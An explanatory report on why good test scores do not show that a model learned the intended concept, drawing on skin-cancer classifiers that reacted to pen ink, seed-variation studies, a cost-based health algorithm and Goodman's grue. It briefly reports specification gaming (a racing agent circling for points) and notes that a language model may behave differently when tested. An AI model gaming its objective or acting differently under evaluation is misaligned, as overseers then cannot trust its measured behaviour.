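# Learned and Intended Concepts: Why Good Test Results Do Not Show That a Model Learned What People Meant

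## What it means for a model to learn a concept

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a model that tells melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, developers collect thousands of pictures with diagnoses attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the diagnoses. The model then has some way of sorting pictures, which is roughly what people mean when they say it has learned a concept. It is harder than it looks to find out whether this is the concept that doctors and patients had in mind, as shown by a skin-cancer classifier that reacted to pen marks.

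### A classifier that reacted to ink

Some dermatologists draw on the skin to mark lesions. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) examines how this ink affected a classifier that was already on the European market as an approved medical device. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a type of model commonly used for images, and its makers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin surface) and their diagnoses.

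The team photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), each with and without violet surgical ink. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the pictures by hand. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
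| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it does not flag. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

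Pen strokes raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, although the moles themselves had not changed. The AUC fell much less, because ink raised melanoma scores throughout the set. The ranking stayed mostly the same while dozens of moles crossed the cut-off. A classifier that had learned only that ink means cancer would rank moles no better than chance when every picture has ink. This one seems to have learned the look of the lesion and to add a good deal to the score for ink. It may have learned more than that, because the cropped pictures did better than the clean ones. Something else around the lesion was perhaps causing false alarms, though a crop also makes the lesion larger in the frame.

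Winkler and colleagues suggest only that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, state more firmly that the ink was around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. The training data are proprietary, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, could not reproduce the original bias exactly and built one on purpose. They took public images, deleted those of benign lesions with ink, and added twenty duplicates of each image of a malignant lesion with ink. Averaged over six training runs, their model reached an AUC of 0.990 on Winkler's unmarked pictures and 0.902 on the marked pictures of the same lesions. A skew of this kind is therefore enough to produce the effect, though the commercial product may have gone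 wrong in a different way.

With other data, a classifier can make the opposite error. Nauta and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied skin images in which some lesions have coloured patches beside them. According to the summary in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), their classifier partly based its "benign" answers on the patches, and pasting patches into pictures of malignant lesions significantly increased misdiagnosis. This error misses cancers, whereas the ink error sends healthy people for biopsies. Researchers are still cleaning up such images, and *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes annotators tracing pen marks by hand, image by image, in a public collection.

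### Training, testing and what "representative" means

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that an objective function measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels, and that training adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce that measure. A model could do well at this by memorising the examples, so developers keep some back. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the usual practice in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which is to split the available examples at random into a training set and a test set. Developers use the training set to guide the choice of rule, and the test set to check whether the model also does well on similar cases it has not seen.

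Because the split is random, the training and test sets come from the same clinics, cameras and habits, in about the same proportions. The test data are therefore representative of the source of the training data, which may not closely resemble the patients who come to a clinic. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis, puts melanoma at 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess in practice and at 30–50% of most test sets for these networks. Representative data also reproduce the source's accidental correlations. If ink goes with melanoma in the training set, it does in the test set too, so using the ink improves a model's score on both.

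The ink-sensitive classifier had done well in tests. *Man against machine* (2018) compared its prototype with 58 dermatologists on 100 images. At the dermatologists' average sensitivity of 86.6%, the prototype's specificity was 82.5% and theirs was 71.3%. In *Man against machine reloaded* (2020), Haenssle, Fink and colleagues tested the market version on 100 new cases against 96 dermatologists, who also had close-up photographs and case notes. The classifier reached a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 76.7%, while the dermatologists' treatment decisions reached 94.1% and 80.4%. On two larger public collections, with 1,100 and 1,511 images, the classifier's AUC was 0.939 and 0.926. Outside collections are a tougher check than a random split, but none of these tests compared a lesion with ink to the same lesion without it.

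### The intended, the specified and the learned concept

A strict definition of "concept" helps show what such scores leave out. If X is the set of all possible dermoscopic images, a concept is a function c that assigns each image x in X a label c(x), either "melanoma" or "benign". Two concepts are the same only if they agree on every image in X, including images nobody has taken yet.

The definition covers a model's answers, not how it reaches them. Leaving out the reasons matters little for judging a model, although one could object that having a concept also means having the right reasons. A bad reason harms a patient only if it leads to a bad answer on some picture, and the definition covers every picture. But nobody can test a model on every picture, so people also want to look inside models.

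Three concepts are in play whenever developers train a model:

- The **intended concept** is the distinction that stakeholders want the model to draw, including in cases nobody has labelled.
- The **specified concept** is the distinction that developers wrote into labels, rewards or instructions. With labels, it amounts to whatever the labelling procedure would yield for a given picture.
- The **learned concept** is the distinction that the trained model in fact draws, on all inputs and not only tested ones.

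Rudner and Toner similarly distinguish an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (the objective the designer writes down) and a revealed specification (what the system does in use). DeepMind researchers had used the same three levels, which Analytics India Magazine reports under the nicknames "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour". In this report, the intended concept differs from an ideal specification because it belongs to everyone the model affects, not just the designer. The learned concept is broader than a revealed specification because it includes how the model would treat inputs that have not come up, as well as its observed behaviour.

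In the skin-cancer case, the intended and specified concepts differ before training starts. A patient wants to know whether the spot will do harm. The physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch, quoted in Healthcare IT News, describe cancer in the clinical sense as a tumour "destined to cause symptoms" and to kill if untreated. A pathologist defines it by how cells and tissue look at one moment. Labels usually record the pathologist's verdict, so they are proxy labels, stand-ins for what people care about. The difference has consequences. Undark (2021) reports that Adamson, Welch and a third physician, Benjamin Mazer, argue that doctors overdiagnose melanoma by flagging spots that would never have proved harmful. Haenssle and colleagues' test set mixes the two standards slightly. Microscopy settled all the malignant cases and 75% of the benign ones, but the remaining lesions were judged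 benign after at least two uneventful years of follow-up, which is closer to what the patient wants to know.

The effect of ink on a mole classifier shows that the learned concept can differ from the specified one. A pathologist's diagnosis of a mole does not change when someone draws next to it, but the classifier's answer changed for about forty of 107 moles. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the general point that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. D'Amour and colleagues point out, however, that a doctor who marks a mole may know things that the picture does not show, such as the patient's history. The ink can then carry real diagnostic information, and the highest-scoring classifier possible on data from that source would have to use it. The ink stops being useful when the classifier is supposed to help with the judgement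 that the ink records.

The learned concept can differ from the intended one even when training goes perfectly. A classifier that reproduced the pathologist's verdict on every possible picture would flag the harmless lesions that pathologists call melanoma, and no test against pathologists' labels could count that as an error. The same test would mark a classifier wrong for calling one of those lesions benign, even though patients want harmless lesions to be classified that way.

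### Developers and stakeholders

Developers choose the data, labels and objective, and train the model. Stakeholders are everyone who uses, relies on or is affected by the model. For a skin-cancer classifier, they include the dermatologist who reads the score and, above all, the patient, who may never learn that a classifier was involved. Developers are usually stakeholders too, but they are a small and unrepresentative group of them.

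A model can meet its developers' stated goal without doing what stakeholders meant, because the stated goal covers only what developers thought to write down, typically as an average over the data they had. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study by Mitre and colleagues of benign lesions on acral skin (palms and soles) in Black patients. With the cut-off at the standard 95% sensitivity, the AI's specificity on these lesions was between 0 and 4.3%, meaning it wrongly flagged nearly all of them. These errors would barely affect an overall score if most of the patients tested were light-skinned.

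Agents that learn by trial and error can likewise fail to learn what people meant, except that their specification is a reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define "specification gaming" as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of Rudner and Toner's examples, a boat in a racing video game did very well on the reward its developers wrote. It earned the most points by circling in a harbour, while repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race.

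### Shortcuts, rival concepts and separating cases

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shape rather than the shape itself.

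At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (which works because the moons were smaller). Shape is the intended concept. The other two are **rival concepts**, meaning concepts other than the intended one that fit the training and test data about as well. They are also **shortcuts**, meaning rival concepts based on an easy cue that goes with the right answer in the data but not in general. Not every rival is a shortcut. For example, the pathologist's idea of melanoma is a rival to the patient's, but it isn't based on an easy cue.

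A **separating case** is an input on which the intended concept and a rival give different answers. A star at the top left separates shape from location but not from pixel-counting. Separating shape from pixel-counting requires a large moon or a small star. For the skin classifier, a benign mole with ink around it is a separating case, and Winkler and colleagues made 107 of these by marking the skin with a pen.

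An **explanation method** is any procedure for working out what a model's output depends on, whether in the input or in the model's internal state. Winkler and colleagues also used one such method, a form of attribution that produces heat maps, and it linked the false alarms to the blue markings. The paired photographs are stronger evidence because the researchers added the ink themselves and saw the scores rise.

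### What a matching score supports

This report examines the claim that when a model matches the labels on representative test data, this is evidence that it will match them about as often on further cases from the same source, but does not show which concept it learned.

Good test results are still useful. D'Amour and colleagues describe them as a kind of contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training source. Testing also rules out many bad concepts. For example, a rule that answers "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel fails because moons have white pixels too.

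It follows from the definitions that two concepts' test scores can differ by at most the share of test cases on which they disagree. If the test contains no separating cases, the intended concept and its rival get the same score. The model may still have learned the intended concept, and often has, but the test cannot show that it did. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for when the same training could produce many models that score equally but behave differently elsewhere.

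Collecting more test data of the same kind does not help either. A million more pictures of stars at the top right would still not distinguish a model that had learned the shape from one that had learned the location. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that different hypotheses about what a language model is aligned to can predict identical behaviour under evaluation and different behaviour outside it. This problem is worse than the one with moles because a language model, unlike a mole, may adapt to being tested, so the range of behaviour that testers see depends partly on the model itself.

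## Why a good test score leaves the learned concept open

A hypothetical hospital has a test set of 1,000 skin images. Of these, 200 show malignant lesions, and doctors drew ink marks beside 185 of them. The other 800 show benign lesions, five of which have marks. Developers test two classifiers on the set. The ink classifier answers "malignant" whenever there is a mark and "benign" otherwise. The disease classifier bases its answer on the lesion but makes random errors on 3% of images, whether or not they have ink marks.

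| Test images | Number | Ink classifier, correct | Disease classifier, correct (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ink | 185 | 185 | 179 |
| Benign, no ink | 795 | 795 | 771 |
| Malignant, no ink | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Benign, with ink | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 970 (97%) |

The ink classifier scores one point higher than the disease classifier. Its sensitivity of 92.5% and specificity of 99.4% would not raise suspicion either. Suppose a clinic then uses both classifiers. Nobody there draws on skin, and one lesion in five is again malignant. The ink classifier labels every lesion benign, so it misses every cancer, but its accuracy is still 80% because 80% of the lesions are benign. The disease classifier still scores 97%.

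Only 20 of the test images are separating cases for these two concepts: the 15 unmarked malignant lesions and the five marked benign ones. The ink classifier gets all 20 wrong, and the disease classifier should get 19 or 20 right. On the other 980 images, ink and disease give the same answer. The disease classifier's errors there show that it is noisy, but not which concept it learned. An ink classifier with random errors on 3% of images would do exactly as well on those 980. The ink classifier loses two percentage points overall by failing every separating case, while the disease classifier loses three to random errors, so the classifier that learned the wrong concept scores higher.

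The ink classifier's lead is also too small to mean much. Exactly one of the classifiers is right on about 49 images, and a split of 29 to 20 could easily happen by chance. Far fewer separating cases are needed to tell the two apart. If the disease classifier makes random errors 3% of the time, it will fail three separating cases in a row about three times in 100,000, so three marked moles would be enough. Telling real classifiers apart usually takes more cases because they can mix cues, as the commercial one with the pen marks seems to have done.

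### The set of models that score alike

D'Amour and colleagues state the general problem in terms of risk, which is a model's average penalty for wrong answers. Let F be the set of models that a given set-up could produce. For a neural network, this means every possible setting of its parameters. Let P be the source of the data. The risk of a model f is then

R(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) drawn from P,

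where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the label is y. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is just the error rate. The models with near-equal risk form a subset of F:

F* = all f in F with R(f) ≤ R_min + ε,

where R_min is the lowest risk that any model in F achieves and ε is a small tolerance. (D'Amour and colleagues leave the tolerance informal and speak of "similar predictive risk".) In these terms, a training pipeline (the whole procedure from data to finished model) is underspecified if it could return many members of F* that behave differently outside P.

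The argument then goes as follows:

1. Training lowers the risk on the training examples, and testing estimates the risk on fresh examples from P. Neither step measures anything else.
2. Inputs that never occur in P add nothing to the risk, and inputs that make up 2% of P can add at most two points of error. Two models can give opposite answers on all such inputs and still both belong to F*.
3. Every member of F* passes the test. Developers who go only by the score therefore have no reason to prefer the member that learned the intended concept, even if there is one.
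4. Something other than the score determines which member they get, such as the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the examples or the design of the network.

A good test score gives no grounds for choosing among the concepts that fit it. These concepts aren't all equally likely to be learned, because training favours some solutions over others, such as simple ones. But the score doesn't show whether this preference favours the intended concept.

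The same problem can occur even in a small model with good data. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a textbook model of an epidemic that has just two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this rate but not β and D separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the first case 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. With their own settings, D'Amour and colleagues found models that fit the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

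### Goodman's emeralds

The logical point is older than machine learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made it with an invented word, "grue", in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. People often misquote the definition, and the web page *Goodman's original definition of grue* gives the exact wording. In short, a thing is grue if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour, if the ones people examine before t are green and the rest are blue.

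Every emerald examined before t and found to be green is also grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first statement predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Holding back some of the emeralds as a test set would not help, because those were also examined before t. A developer has the same problem when all the training and test data come from one hospital, because the test results cannot distinguish between concepts that differ only on data from elsewhere.

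Goodman's example is one case of a wider problem. Swoyer (2003), in *Supplement to Relativism*, notes that many different curves pass through any set of plotted points, however large, so people need some way to limit the hypotheses they consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), grue shows that learning from examples requires distinguishing predicates that can be projected onto new cases from those that cannot. Goodman proposed separating them by their history, since "green" has a long record of use in past predictions and "grue" has none. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is a good enough reason, but any reason has to come from something other than the observed emeralds.

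The objection that nobody would seriously form a concept like grue does not apply to ink. "There is a purple line in the picture" is a simpler rule than anything in a dermatology textbook, and a network has no history of using one rule rather than the other. Developers do have one advantage over Goodman's gem collector. The collector cannot examine a later emerald ahead of time, but developers can mark a benign mole with a pen now and test the network on a picture of it. They can do this only for rival concepts that someone has thought of, and for the rest they are no better off than the collector.

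### What a score of 97% guarantees

The score is still useful as an estimate of long-run accuracy on data from the same source. If a classifier gets 970 of 1,000 independent cases right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or 0.54 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is therefore about one point either side, from 96% to 98%. The score on another batch of 1,000 would vary a little more, by about a point and a half, because the new batch has its own sampling noise.

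The interval is valid only if the cases are independent and the developers did not use the test images to choose the model. Ten photographs of one patient, for example, are not independent. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The average score was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. A developer who chose a run by its test score could keep one above 95% and report what looked like an improvement. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

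Nearly all of that variation was noise from the finite test set. Jordan estimates that true same-source accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. So in ordinary training, the guarantee holds well for whichever model the seed produces. One exception is the large version of the language model BERT. When Jordan repeatedly fine-tuned it (trained the already trained model further on a specific task), true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about two points.

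Networks with equal accuracy can give different answers, even on familiar data. Jordan's networks had the same error rate but made different errors. In one pair of test photographs, 36% of the networks got the first right, 61% got the second right, and about 22% got both right, which is what one would expect if the two errors were independent.

### Identical training, different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers mostly at Google, looked for such differences in systems close to practical use. They trained several copies of a model with the same data, design and settings, in most cases varying only the random seed. After checking that the copies scored about equally on ordinary held-out data, they gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular requirement. They wanted to see whether the copies' scores differed on these tests, because a drop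 of the same size in every copy would have been caused by something in the data or the design.

One of their medical systems grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies that differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Such systems are meant for clinics that have few doctors and use whatever camera is available. The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 cases, against 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller sets produce more scatter. The researchers allowed for this and still found a difference that chance would rarely produce (one-sided p = 0.007). They also compared how well two of the copies were calibrated, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies. The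 two copies' calibration was nearly identical on all four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

Their skin-condition classifier gave weaker evidence. Accuracy within particular skin types varied more between the ten copies than overall accuracy did, so an auditor would have judged some copies less fair than others. Small samples could explain this variation for most skin types. The variation looked systematic only for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin tone (798 cases, p = 0.03), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

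D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger model that had first trained on about 300 million images. They tested both groups on damaged versions of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
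|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard test. The increase was much smaller for changes in brightness and on ObjectNet. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the damaged pictures. The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed, so using a larger model did not reliably remove the problem.

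These tests show that the copies differ, but not what concept each one uses. A language experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to showing that. They trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences about people in various professions, where the wording determines the answer but a model could rely on stereotypes instead. The correlation between a model's preference for "he" or "she" and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. Earlier work had found nearly the same range, 0.31 to 0.55, across models of entirely different types. Models with stronger stereotypes scored hardly any better on the ordinary test, so the stereotype was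 a shortcut that the task did not require.

Models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients used the ward's routine as a shortcut. Doctors usually order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones when they are worried, so the time of a test reflects the doctor's concern as well as the state of the patient's kidneys. When researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that do not bear directly on the diagnosis, all 15 models got worse, by widely varying amounts. Two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their yes-or-no decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

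D'Amour and colleagues think their method underestimates the problem. Changing the seed reaches only a small part of F*, and developers make many other choices for convenience that leave the score the same.

### Data that reward the wrong cue, and data that do not separate the cues

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can learn a rival concept. In the first, which they call a structural failure, the model scores better on the data by using the wrong cue, such as ink marks that record a doctor's judgement. Careful training on such data makes the problem worse, and every well-trained copy should have the same defect. In the second, which is underspecification proper, the intended concept could score as well as any rival, but the data contain too few cases that distinguish them, so well-trained copies may differ.

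In the invented hospital, a small change in how accurately a classifier reads the lesion can change which cue scores higher. Suppose the classifier can use both the ink and its own reading of the lesion, which is wrong 3% of the time. Among the 190 marked images, calling everything malignant gets 185 right, while trusting the reading gets about 184. Among the 810 unmarked images, calling everything benign gets 795 right, while trusting the reading gets about 786. Ink alone scores higher in both groups, so the classifier does best on these data by using the wrong cue. If the reading is wrong only 1% of the time, trusting it gets about 188 of the marked images and 802 of the unmarked ones right, and the intended concept scores 99% to the ink rule's 98%. At an error rate of 2%, both rules score 98%, so the score is no basis for choosing between them. The images and labels are the same in all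 three cases. Only the model's accuracy at reading the disease from the picture differs, and developers rarely know that accuracy in advance.

The two problems also have different remedies. When using the wrong cue raises the score, developers must change the data or the objective, or accept a lower score on data from the old source. When the data only fail to separate the cues, developers can add a requirement without lowering the score, at least in principle. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example from the kidney system, where a model given no time stamps scored just as well on ordinary test data.

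Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal underspecification, but it cannot show that a model learned the intended concept. If ten copies fail a stress test in different ways, the training data did not determine which concept they would learn. Copies that agree may all have learned what people meant, but they may also all have learned to detect ink.

### Measuring underspecification since 2020

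D'Amour and colleagues showed that the members of F* vary, but not how large F* is. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes a measure called the "degree of underspecification". It is the share of all possible models, by volume, taken up by the largest group whose members have low training and validation risk but almost always disagree on data from elsewhere. Taken literally, this is too strict for the yes-or-no problems it is defined for, since three classifiers with two possible answers cannot all disagree about the same picture. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a softer version, in which they train several models at once, penalise any two for reacting to the same small changes in the input, and see how many they can get that still fit the data. When the task was to answer questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave identical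 answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, scores on familiar data cannot be used to choose a model for unfamiliar data.

A cleaner test requires a task in which every rival concept is known. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is good if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket, so "(())" passes and "))((" fails. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings where the rules agree. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree,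 most models fell into two groups when scored by the nesting rule, one with accuracy near 0% and one with high accuracy. The models differed in depth and other settings as well as in seed, so chance alone does not explain the split. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, and all those trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, learned the counting rule. If nesting was the intended concept, retraining such a network with new seeds would have produced the same wrong rule each time.

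A third, smaller group of models judged the separating strings by the first bracket alone. They cannot have done this on ordinary strings, because the first bracket gives the wrong answer for half of the bad ones and the models were at least 99% accurate. They therefore used one rule for familiar strings and another for unfamiliar ones, which makes grue seem less contrived. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

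Jordan measured the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data across 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, which is seven or eight times as much but still small in absolute terms. Other properties vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. Over just ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83 points.

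Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variance to the usual uncertainty: new SE² = SE² + δ_A² + δ_B², where SE is the standard error of the difference between models A and B, and each δ is the standard deviation of one model's score across seeds. If the standard error is 0.7 points and each δ is one point, the uncertainty more than doubles to about 1.6 points, and many published winners would no longer be clearly better. The correction may be somewhat too large, because it takes δ from scores on finite test sets, and Jordan's results suggest that part of this variation is sampling noise that SE already covers.

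The evidence for language models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, very small by current standards, and finds that training mostly went the same way regardless of the seed, apart from a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much word predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions of larger models grew closer again late in training, but those of the smallest models never did. Scale may therefore reduce the effect of chance. But predictions converged sooner and more reliably for common words and grammatical words like "the" than for rare words and words that carry most of the content.

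## Stating what stakeholders meant before testing

A separating case is useful only if somebody can say what its right answer is. This is easy for a mole with ink beside it. In other cases the labels themselves specify the wrong concept, so a model can learn it very well and still miss the intended one.

### When the label is the wrong concept

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to score patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The researchers had scores, diagnoses, laboratory results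 and insurance claims for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

The software used one year's insurance data to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

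The reason is that the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though the software did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

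Cost was an understandable choice of label because the programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the hospitals wanted to know which patients would benefit most from extra help. They assumed that these would be the patients with the greatest needs, and the developers then used cost to stand for need. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions, which reduced one measure of the bias by more than four-fifths.

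A label can also be accurate without measuring what stakeholders meant. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have treated asthmatic patients as outpatients, without the care that had lowered their risk.

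The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. The team was sure that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and it knew ways to fix that. But it chose logistic regression over the networks because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

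Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It had the best AUC of the five types they compared (0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression). It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, and it had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma one. Because the model is a sum of separate terms, they could delete or redraw the asthma term.

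A repair like this would not improve the test score. In the slides for his 2022 talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns these patterns. He adds that the same model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how likely a patient is to die given the usual care, whereas a hospital deciding on admission wants to know how likely the patient is to die without that care.

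The test favours a model that answers the insurer's question. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. Developers score each prediction by its squared error, (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. On records of patients who received intensive care, always predicting 5% gives an average error of 0.0475, while always predicting 20%, the right answer for the hospital, gives 0.07. The separating case is an asthmatic patient sent home with pneumonia. Few records of such patients exist, and creating more by withholding care would be unethical, but a doctor can still write down what the model should answer for them.

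### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they cannot observe traits like extraversion directly and have to rely on questionnaires. They use the term **construct validity** for how well a measurement captures the idea it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds of construct validity, and the table applies them to the use of cost as a measure of health need.

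| Kind of validity | What it asks | Cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look right at first sight? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more. |
| Content | Does it cover every important part of the idea? | No, since it leaves out illness that nobody treated. |
| Ecological | Is it relevant to real settings? | Partly, since the data come from real patients but reflect the care they received, not the care they needed. |
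| Predictive | Does it forecast what it should? | It forecasts spending well, but understates Black patients' illness. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same idea? | Largely, since cost and illness are highly correlated. |
| Discriminant | Is it unrelated to measures of other things? | No, since it also reflects access to care. |

Cost passes the convergent check but fails the discriminant check. A developer who tested only whether cost rises with illness would have found good support for using it.

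Combining many tests does not necessarily solve the problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical methods that estimate a language model's underlying abilities from its scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The "abilities" these methods find are often stand-ins for the model's size. Averaging over many tests reduces random error but does not remove an influence that all the tests share.

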